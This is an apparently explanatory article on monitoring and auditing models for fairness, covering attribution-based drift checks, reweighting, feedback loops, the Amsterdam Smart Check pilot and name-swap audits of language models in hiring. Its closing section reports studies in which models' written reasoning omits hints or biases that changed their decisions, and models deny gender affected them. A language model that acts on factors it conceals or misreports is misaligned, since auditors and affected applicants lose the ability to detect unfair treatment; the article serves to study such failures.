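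Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares whole distributions of attributions instead of rankings. The method adapts the inspector from the equal treatment test, which now uses SHAP values to distinguish earlier applicants from new ones instead of men from women. An AUC of 0.5 means the lender's model is handling new applicants much as it handled earlier ones. A higher AUC indicates a shift, and the inspector's weights show which inputs changed.

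Monitoring attributions can detect changes that checking each input separately would miss. Suppose a late payment lowers the score more when income is low, and late payments become concentrated among people with low incomes. The overall distributions of income and late payments could both stay the same, but the attributions would change. Mougan Navarro reports that, in tests on synthetic and real data, this approach was more sensitive to changes in model behaviour than methods based on the data's distribution. Like the original test, this approach doesn't require data on outcomes.

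This method can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to repayment. If a recession makes short job histories riskier but the same kinds of people apply, the model will give them the same scores for the same reasons. The attributions won't change, and the lender will be able to tell only from repayment data that the scores are now wrong. A shift in the attributions also isn't evidence of unfairness in itself, because it might affect men and women equally. To check, the lender can run the original inspector on each month's applicants and see whether it gets better at telling men from women.

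### Finding the input behind a widening gap

When the gap between groups does widen, the lender can split it among the inputs for both periods and compare the results. The refitted logistic regression gave men an average score 0.14 higher than women's. Suppose the gap rises to 0.23:

| Input | Part of the gap before | Part of the gap now |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Years in current job | 0.06 | 0.15 |
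| Late payments | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Total | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The whole increase comes from years in the current job. The analyst finds that applicants now enter the date they started their current role on a new form, while on the old one they entered the date they joined their employer. Many women had changed roles after returning from leave, so their job histories now look shorter. The lender can correct the form without changing the model.

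Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022) built FairCanary, a monitoring system based on this kind of comparison. It ranks each group's scores, divides them into bins, and subtracts one group's average from the other's in each bin. With ten bins, for example, it compares the lowest-scoring tenth of women with the lowest-scoring tenth of men, and so on. The comparison requires neither outcomes nor an approval threshold. FairCanary splits each bin's gap among the inputs by reusing attributions it has already calculated for individual predictions, so explaining the gap for another pair of groups takes little extra computation.

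The researchers tested FairCanary on a simulated model that predicts salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second of three days, they introduced a bug that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree, which lowered each affected woman's predicted salary by $20,000. The gap between women's and men's predictions went from $156 on the first day to −$8,677 on the second, where a negative number means lower predictions for women. FairCanary attributed most of the gap to education, and the gap closed when the researchers removed the bug.

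The size of the gap doesn't match the paper's other figures. Only a fifth of the job seekers had postgraduate degrees, so a loss of $20,000 for each woman with one should lower women's average by about $4,000. The direction and cause of the gap are clear, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

The same simulation shows why the choice of threshold matters. On the day of the bug, the impact ratio was 0.99 for salaries above $50,000, 0.85 above $100,000 and 0.66 above $200,000, so an alarm set to fire below 0.8 would have fired only at the $200,000 threshold. The difference in selection rates never exceeded 0.083, so an alarm set to fire above 0.1 would not have fired at all.

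But the demonstration used a single bin, which reduces FairCanary's measure to the difference between two averages. It therefore didn't test the comparison by rank, which could reveal opposite gaps at the top and bottom of the distribution. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that gaps measured without outcomes only approximate real discrimination, and recommend using their measure alongside conventional ones.

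### Current practice and tools

Research on monitoring has focused much more on accuracy than on fairness. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 publications, including 100 academic papers and 36 preprints, company blogs, tool documentation and similar sources. Eight named fairness as a goal, while 45 aimed to detect worsening performance. The review left out large language models.

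Most of the fairness monitors compared either decisions or error rates between groups, and few used counterfactual tests. Explanation monitoring was less common than fairness monitoring and usually meant tracking attributions over time, most often with SHAP. The review lists 16 publications that measure fairness, and none of them is among the 18 it classes as industrial evaluations. Monitoring may well work in practice, but there is little published evidence of a monitor catching unfair treatment in a working system.

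The review also found that practitioners often decide what to monitor after something has gone wrong. Many of the tools from outside academia assume that outcomes are available, so a lender could use them only on approved applicants. Specialised commercial products such as Arthur AI and Superwise often covered fairness or explanations, while cloud providers' tools and open-source software rarely did. Naveed and colleagues group fairness and explanations under "responsible ML", so buyers need to check which one a product offers. They count Google's Vertex AI, for example, because it monitors interpretability.

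The available tools have changed since the review's search ended in early 2025. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can keep using it (AWS's *Clarify availability change*). It now advises customers to calculate the bias measures themselves and to use the SHAP library directly, as Clarify does internally. AWS also publishes free monitoring code built partly on Evidently, an open-source monitoring tool.

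| Tool | Comparison between groups | Use of attributions | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Clarify | Selection rates and other measures, with a confidence interval | Compares the ranking of inputs with the training data | Existing customers only |
| AWS's monitoring code with Evidently | Selection rates, error rates and precision for each group | Runs SHAP on a schedule | Open source |
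| FairCanary | Scores of people at the same rank in each group | Splits the gap among the inputs | Research system from 2022 |
| Mougan Navarro's skshift and explanationspace | Whether attributions reveal a person's group | Tests whether attributions have changed | Open-source Python packages |

The replacement code gives an organisation more control but takes more work to set up. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* lists default alarm levels for accuracy and for drift in the inputs, but users must define their own limits for gaps between groups. In one of the ready-made versions, the default drift alarm fires when more than 30% of the inputs have drifted. In a model with 30 inputs, at least ten would have to drift, so the alarm would miss a fault like the lender's new form, which changed only one. Another version lets users name critical inputs that each trigger an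 alert on their own, and known proxies such as years in the current job belong on that list.

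## Retraining the model and checking it before release

Not every alert requires retraining. When the lender's new form shortened women's recorded job histories, correcting the form was enough. Retraining on the faulty records would have made things worse, because job histories recorded before and after the new form weren't comparable.

### Choosing a remedy

| What the analyst finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
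| An input is wrong for one group | Correct the input, including in past records |
| The label is wrong, or staff record it unevenly | Correct the label or train on a different one |
| The records include too few people from one group | Collect more records, or give the existing ones more weight |
| The data is sound, but the lender decides the gap is too large | Add a constraint to training, or change the approval thresholds |

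Correcting a wrong input or label removes the error, while the other remedies can at best offset it and can distort accurate data.

Reweighting makes some records count more than others in training. One version gives each record the weight 1/P(s | y), where s is the person's sex and y is the label. In the lender's sample, 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women repaid. Women are 40% of the people who repaid, so each gets a weight of 2.5, and each man who repaid gets 1.67. Among people who defaulted, women get 1.67 and men get 2.5. The model then trains as if men and women repaid equally often. This correction makes sense if the true repayment rates are equal and staff recorded defaults unevenly. If the recorded rates are right, the model will tend to overestimate women's chances of repaying, and the lender will lose money on some of the extra loans.

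Attributions can also guide changes to the data. *FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2025) pairs each person with a similar person from the other group and measures how much the score changes when only the protected attribute changes. It then uses Shapley values to find the inputs that contribute most to this change, replaces them with the paired person's values, and retrains the model. The method would find nothing to edit at the example lender, because changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes her score. It is also hard to justify when the records are accurate, since it replaces facts about one person with facts about another.

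A training constraint limits a chosen gap between groups while the model learns. Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method trains a series of models, increasing the penalty for mistakes that widen the gap after each model, and then combines them in a weighted mixture. Threshold adjustment gives each group its own cut-off without changing the model. For example, the lender might approve men who score above 0.86 and women who score above 0.80. US lenders generally can't set cut-offs by sex, and the same restriction may also rule out training constraints and reweighting by sex.

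### Why deleting an input often fails

Deleting a suspect input can widen the gap between groups, because retraining can shift weight onto correlated inputs. In the lender's refitted logistic regression, income added 0.20 to the gap between men's and women's scores, years in the current job added 0.06, and late payments subtracted 0.12, for a total of 0.14. Suppose the lender deletes years in the current job. If that input has a correlation of 0.6 with income and neither is related to late payments, retraining raises the weight on income from 0.5 to roughly 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68. Income then adds 0.68 × 0.4 = 0.27 to the gap, so the total rises to 0.15, and the model loses some accuracy.

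Deleting the protected attribute itself can achieve just as little. In an unplanned comparison, Narla ran the same law school records through one pipeline that kept race as an input and another that removed it. The gap between racial groups in predicted bar passage was 0.351 with race and 0.342 without it. Deletion works better when no other input can stand in for the missing one, but the lender has to retrain the model and measure the gap again to find out whether it worked.

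### When decisions become training data

Suppose applicants who have recently returned from a career break repay 90% of the time, which is above the lender's threshold of 6/7. The lender has made only 20 such loans and, by bad luck, five of them defaulted. The model therefore estimates a repayment rate of 75%, and the lender refuses all these applicants. When the lender retrains the model a year later, it has no new loans to them, so the estimate stays too low. If the model had overestimated their repayment rate instead, the lender would have made the loans, and the recorded defaults would have corrected the estimate.

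This is a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions determine its next training data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives similar examples from hiring, where employers learn only about the people they hired, and from policing, where police record crime only in the areas they patrol. It also describes a loop in which the decision affects the outcome. If a lender charges a higher interest rate to someone it considers risky, the higher payments may themselves cause a default. People who give up on a system also disappear from its data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a speech recognition system that only native speakers keep using, so it trains only on their speech.

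Retraining more often does not break the loop. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted people can end up arbitrarily far from the solution that full data would give, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) finds that lenders who never make exploratory loans can keep their thresholds too high and select too few people from minority groups.

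The small sample of loans to people the model would refuse can break this loop as well as help with monitoring. If the lender approves 50 people returning from career breaks, it should expect 45 to repay and five to default, for a profit of 45 − 6 × 5 = 15 units. If the model's estimate of a 75% repayment rate had been right, the expected loss would have been about 38 units, which is the risk the lender takes to test that estimate.

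The loop can also disable a fairness check. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that the gap in true positive rates is always zero if the lender calculates it only on approved applicants. Everyone in that data who repaid had been approved, so the rate is 100% for both groups. They instead predict whether refused applicants would have repaid and include those predictions, which adds an error equal to each group's refusal rate multiplied by the average error of its predictions. If the lender refuses 65% of women and underestimates the refused women's repayment rate by 10 percentage points, the repayment rate for all women will look 6.5 points too low.

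A remedy for bias can affect borrowers as well as the data. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models credit scores that rise after a repayment, fall after a default and stay the same after a refusal. If repaying adds 20 points and defaulting subtracts 60, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only when the chance of repayment is above 75%. A lender that closed the gap in approval rates between men and women by lending to women whose chance of repayment was well below 75% would leave many of them with worse credit than if it had refused them.

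### A pipeline that blocks release

Many organisations automate the steps from training a model to deploying it. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness limits to such a pipeline. The pipeline blocks a model if the demographic parity gap or the equalized odds gap between men and women exceeds 0.05 on a validation set (data held back from training). It stores SHAP and LIME explanations with each version. After release, it retrains the model if the incoming data has shifted too far over 30 days.

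The main test used records of 303 heart patients. The first model, which used boosted trees, had a parity gap of 0.31, well over the limit. After reweighting, the gap was 0.04 and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

But the first model had an equalized odds gap of 0.00, so it was equally accurate for men and women, both with and without heart disease. When error rates are equal, the parity gap is

gap = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

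TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1, so the rates of heart disease among men and women must have differed by at least 31 percentage points. The limit blocked a model because its predictions reflected a real difference in disease rates, and the reweighting that satisfied the limit raised the equalized odds gap to 0.03. Patients need a correct diagnosis, and it is hard to see how equal rates of diagnosis help them.

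Applying both limits can also rule out accurate models. At the lender, 60% of men and 40% of women repay. With those base rates, no model can meet both limits if its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by more than 0.50 in either group. The current model's difference for men is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625, so to meet both limits it would have to get worse at distinguishing men who repay from men who don't.

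The validation set, a fifth of the 303 patients or about 61 people, is also too small for a limit of 0.05. With 30 men and 30 women and diagnosis rates near 50%, a model with no true gap would exceed the limit by chance about 70% of the time. A model with a true gap of 0.10 would pass about 23% of the time. That model would have a better than 70% chance of passing at least once in five attempts if the pipeline retrained it and checked it on a fresh sample each time.

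Hossain and colleagues also tried the pipeline on 70,000 patients, where all three models passed without correction. Their evidence on monitoring is weaker. The 30-day drift test was a simulation, and they report a parity gap of 0.07 in production that triggered no alert, but say elsewhere that the gap stayed within 0.05.

The lender can use a fixed limit such as 0.05 to decide when to hold a release for investigation, but not to justify the release itself, because the limit is a convention and the right criterion depends on the decision. The lender should choose its criterion and sample size before training, and have a person review every failure instead of letting the software retrain until a model passes.

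### Threshold adjustment on eight datasets

Organisations often choose threshold adjustment because it works on a model they can't retrain. Narla's FAPE evaluation (Fairness Auditing for Production Environments) tested Fairlearn's version on 21 model-dataset combinations in areas such as criminal justice, lending and health care. The adjustment narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05.

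The method worked better than the nine successes suggest. Four of the five failures came from tiny groups, such as the single Native American defendant in one test set, and disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people. The fifth disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. However, five of the 14 cases use the same law school records, so they are not independent evidence.

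The three cases that got worse changed very little. The largest increase was from 0.009 to 0.031, and that case compared types of business, not groups of people. The one nearly fair case that improved, a model predicting default on LendingClub loans, had a bigger problem. Its parity gap was only 0.024, but it flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After adjustment the ratio fell to 0.97 because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%, although only 20% defaulted. Part of this increase came from the software maximising balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal importance, and Narla did not separate this effect from that of the fairness constraint.

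The example lender's gap of 0.15 falls between the two ranges. Narla's only evidence for gaps below 0.1 comes from three models trained on one health survey, so the lender would have to test the adjustment on its own data.

To test the cumulative-sum alarm on simulated drift, Narla moved each adjusted model's gap 60% of the way back to its original value. The alarm flagged nine models almost immediately, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.1, and flagged five more during the simulated shift. It never flagged the other seven. The size of each shift was fixed in advance, so the test can't show how quickly fairness declines in real use.

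### How a fairness constraint changes the explanations

A retrained model needs a new SHAP report, even if its inputs are the same. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, trained four kinds of model on three datasets, then retrained them with a constraint on equalized odds between Black and non-Black people. They ranked the inputs by average SHAP value before and after, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

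ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n)

Here d is the number of places an input moved and n is the number of inputs. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. With seven inputs, swapping two adjacent inputs gives 0.96.

| Data | Inputs | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infections in children | 7 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
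| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 9 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Bleeding in heart patients | 210 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The logistic regressions barely changed, while inputs in the neural network for infections typically moved nearly two places in a ranking of seven. The changes also differed by race. For that network, the correlation was 0.57 among Black children and 0.75 among other children.

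The correlations are more informative than the paper's significance marks. A mark for rankings that "differ significantly" means only that a test failed to show that the old and new rankings were related. This happens easily with seven inputs, and even rankings with a correlation of 0.93 are marked. The study compared one original model with one constrained model in each case, so ordinary retraining might have caused some of the reordering.

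The constraint substantially reduced the equalized odds gaps in the infection and reoffending data, but sometimes led to much worse performance. The neural network for infections detected 53% of cases before the constraint and 1.5% after it. It came close to equal error rates by missing almost every infection in both groups. An auditor who looked only at the gap and the new SHAP ranking would not have known that the model had become useless.

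### Auditing a model that keeps changing

An outside audit describes one version of a model, which the owner may replace a month later. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a way for the owner to update the model without changing the result of the audit. The owner discloses what kinds of model it might switch to, such as random forests of a certain size. The auditor estimates the current model's demographic parity gap from a sample of its decisions, then identifies models of the disclosed kinds with the same gap, within some tolerance. The owner can switch to any of these. This is less restrictive than requiring a new model to make the same decisions on the auditor's test cases, which could prevent almost any useful update.

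The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how many different gaps the new kind of model can produce. For example, a model can approve or refuse two women and one man in eight ways, but these give only five values for the women's approval rate minus the man's. Ajarra and Basu base a measure on this idea, the SP dimension (for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity). They prove that an auditor can find at least one suitable replacement, to any chosen accuracy, exactly when this dimension is finite. The SP dimension is never larger than the standard measure of how hard a kind of model is to learn, so auditing the gap can require less information than learning to copy the model.

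The guarantee can still require a lot of data. For a list of 1,000 possible replacements, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a worst-case figure of about 86,000 decisions. Far fewer were enough in small experiments. With 1,000 records, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on student data, although the paper's text gives errors below 0.005. Finding every suitable replacement is harder, and the authors prove that neither task is possible for kinds of model with unlimited flexibility.

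The result assumes that the applicants stay the same, and it preserves only the size of the gap, so two models with the same gap can still refuse different women. The lender's auditor could keep a private set of test applications and score them with every new version of the model, which would reveal both kinds of change.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried most of these safeguards on a model for screening welfare applications. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of it and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented the city from sharing.

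Caseworkers in Amsterdam send suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, republished by the Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them.

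The city chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, whose labels it admitted were open to subjective interpretation. Over half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

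A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, but in March 2022 it still called for the experiment to end. It argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
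| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the last. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones in this data were worth investigating, so equalising one measure would tend to unbalance another. The city chose to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

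In 2022, the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

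The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The difference in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the gap between parents and non-parents widened. The model had no nationality input, so reweighting could work only by changing the curves for the 15 inputs, and those curves applied to everyone.

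In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which is plausible given how common "investigation worthy" cases were in the training data. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The weights may have overcorrected for applicants who differed from those in the old records, and some of the change may have been chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 women and 12.3% of 800 men, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but the difference would not be statistically significant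 (z of about 1.6).

The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. The article says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, leaving the city with no comparison. Neither account describes anyone tracing the original gap to particular inputs before reweighting, although the model's readable curves would have made that fairly easy.

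The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch people. It promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

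## Why large language models are harder to explain

Suppose the example lender also uses a large language model to screen CVs from people who want to work there. This kind of model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. For each applicant, the lender sends a provider a prompt containing the job description, the CV and an instruction to answer yes or no to an interview. The lender's first loan model was much simpler:

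| | Loan model | Language model screening a CV |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Three named numbers | Hundreds of words in any order |
| Learned numbers | Three weights and a constant | Billions of weights |
| Output | One score | Any text, such as a yes, a salary or a paragraph of reasons |
| Instructions | None | A prompt that the lender can reword |
| Access | The lender can read every weight | Often only the provider can |

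Every loan application has a value for years in the current job, so the lender can compare men and women on it. In a CV, the same fact might appear as a pair of dates, a line about raising children or a gap that the applicant doesn't mention. Text is also full of proxies for demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine language models in which the prose of CVs revealed demographic identity even after de-identification.

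The loan model's weight of 0.15 applies only to job history, but no single weight in a language model does. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. With two neurons, for example, a network could represent retail experience as (1, 0), speaking Spanish as (−0.5, 0.87) and being a woman as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three, so an auditor can't tell from that neuron alone which one is present.

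A model's decisions also depend on the prompt. In tests of older models, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that asking for reasons along with the decision made the models 15% to 26% less likely to hire a candidate. An audit of one prompt may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model. It may also become outdated, because providers regularly update the model behind a given name (Lukk, 2026, *FairFund-Bench*).

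### Applying SHAP to words

SHAP can treat each word of a CV as an input. It needs a number to explain, such as the probability that the model answers yes. If the provider doesn't reveal this probability, the auditor has to estimate it by sending the same CV many times and counting the yes answers.

Explaining a score is expensive even when the probability is available. A 500-word CV has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of words, so SHAP has to sample them. One way is to add the words in a random order and run the model after each addition, which takes 500 runs per order. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* that scoring 1,000 CVs with GPT-4.1 cost about $10. At that price, ten orders would cost about $50 per CV, and ten is a small sample for 500 words. Treating each of eight sections of the CV as a single input reduces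 this to 256 runs, or about $2.60. But if the name of a women's college lowered the score, the auditor would learn only that something in the education section did.

It is also unclear how to represent a missing word. When SHAP leaves out an applicant's job history, it substitutes another applicant's, but a word has no obvious substitute. Deleting "never" from "I have never missed a target" reverses the meaning. Replacing it with a blank leaves the sentence incomplete, and the model may score the CV lower because it looks careless. Both methods measure the model's response to the damaged text as well as to the missing word.

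SHAP can also make bias hard to notice when several words reveal the same information. Suppose a first name, a pronoun and a women's college all reveal that an applicant is a woman, and the model lowers her probability of an interview by 0.06 if it sees any of them. SHAP averages each word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. The first of the three cues to be added gets the whole 0.06, and each is first in a third of the orders, so each is assigned 0.02. A reader could easily overlook three values that small in a list of 500 words. Deleting any one of the cues wouldn't change the model's output either, because the other two would still reveal that the applicant is a woman.

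Even with accurate word attributions, it would be harder to calculate how much each input contributes to a gap between groups than it is for the loan model. The loan model calculation averages each input's attribution among men and among women, but the fortieth word might be "managed" in one CV and "Leeds" in another. The auditor would have to sort the words into categories first, and the result would depend on the categories chosen.

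### Paired prompts

Auditors usually make controlled changes to the text instead. They make two copies of a CV that differ only in a detail that suggests the applicant's group, such as the name, and give each to the model separately. This applies the flip test to text and resembles experiments in which researchers send employers matched applications from fictitious people.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this method on 14 models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for 6,006 real US job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The models answered yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

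Only pairs with different decisions reveal a preference. For GPT-3.5, the oldest model, the White candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether a difference this large could be chance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts, so χ² is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

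### Why hiring audits disagree

Other audits have reached quite different results. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) also asked for interview decisions, but let the models reason first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) compared ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked for salary estimates, among other things.

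| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 24,024 pairs each for race | GPT-3.5 favours White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. Later models show no gap or favour Black names by up to 3.01 points and women by up to 5.80. |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | 7 models, 1,336 CVs with job descriptions | Five models favour women and five favour Black names, by about 3 to 5 points |
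| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 models, 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons is significant after correction |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 models, 2,484 CVs in 12 versions each | Average salary estimates are 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 7 models from 2023–24, 120 CVs | Women are 14.46% more likely to be hired, but most models recommend lower pay for them |

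Some of these results are compatible. A model can recommend interviewing more women and still suggest lower salaries for them, so an audit of its interview recommendations alone would miss the bias in pay.

Measured bias also depends on how a prompt signals a person's group. In the salary study, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as name, with phrases such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. To isolate the effect of name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised estimates in three of four models when the prompt told the model to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four when it specified a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the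 rest. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of measured bias varied with the cue used to signal a group.

The format of the question can also affect the bias a model shows. Lukk tested 14 models on requests for financial aid. When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White ones. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring, but not in lending or triage. In their rankings, being listed first improved rank by 0.11 places, which was at least about as large as any demographic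 effect they measured.

Audits can also go wrong through ordinary errors in how they compare groups. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, Black applicants appeared to do 0.32 points worse under a reworded prompt, but the two groups had received different applications. When both groups received the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Gao and colleagues attribute their reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial stage of learning from text. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, and Lukk notes that earlier audits of GPT-3.5 alone had reached conflicting conclusions.

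Most of these gaps are small by the standards of the four-fifths rule. If a model selects 56% of one group, a gap of three points gives an impact ratio of about 0.95. Anzenberg and colleagues found much larger disparities by measuring outcomes instead. They ran nine language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. The lowest impact ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across models. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian applicants and 59.3% of Native American ones.

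Since the models never saw a name, these gaps must come from the rest of the CV, and even a perfect name-swap test would have missed them. They may reflect proxies, real differences in how well candidates fit the jobs, or both. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model had a ratio of 0.957 and predicted success better, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

### Whether written reasoning reveals bias

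Many models write out a chain of thought before answering. If it listed everything that affected the decision, an auditor could just read it, but Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that auditors cannot assume it does. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, features planted in a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

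Developers have since trained reasoning models to write much longer chains of thought, but these still often omit what influenced the answer. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Young tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young's figures are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

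A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a company that receives only the answers will miss most of them. Some providers show a summary of the reasoning, but *Value Leakage* (2026) points out that the summary may also be incomplete.

Those hints had nothing to do with race or sex. The study by Arcuschin and colleagues is closer to the lender's problem. It looks for factors that change decisions without appearing as reasons, in four steps:

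1. A language model reads 30 inputs, such as CVs, and suggests concepts that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each input, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens or removes it.
3. The audited model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether the concept matters.
4. Where the decision changed, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the concept. If it does so in more than 30% of responses, the method discards the concept.

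In one example, two loan applications had the same financial details but different sentences about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, citing the same debt-to-income ratio for both decisions. An auditor reading either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

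The researchers tested the method by instructing a model to be biased. The method found 34 of the 40 biases they had told the model to hide, and correctly discarded all 40 that the model stated openly.

A decision can be unfair even when the model openly mentions the factor that influenced it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the method discarded many more of Grok's biases. An auditor who looked only at the biases that remained might wrongly conclude that Grok was less biased.

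Asking a model directly whether it was biased doesn't reliably reveal bias. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, gave seven models dilemmas involving two people, such as a disagreement at work, and asked whether gender had affected their decisions. Swapping the two people's genders changed 8.12% of decisions, yet the models often reported that gender had no influence.

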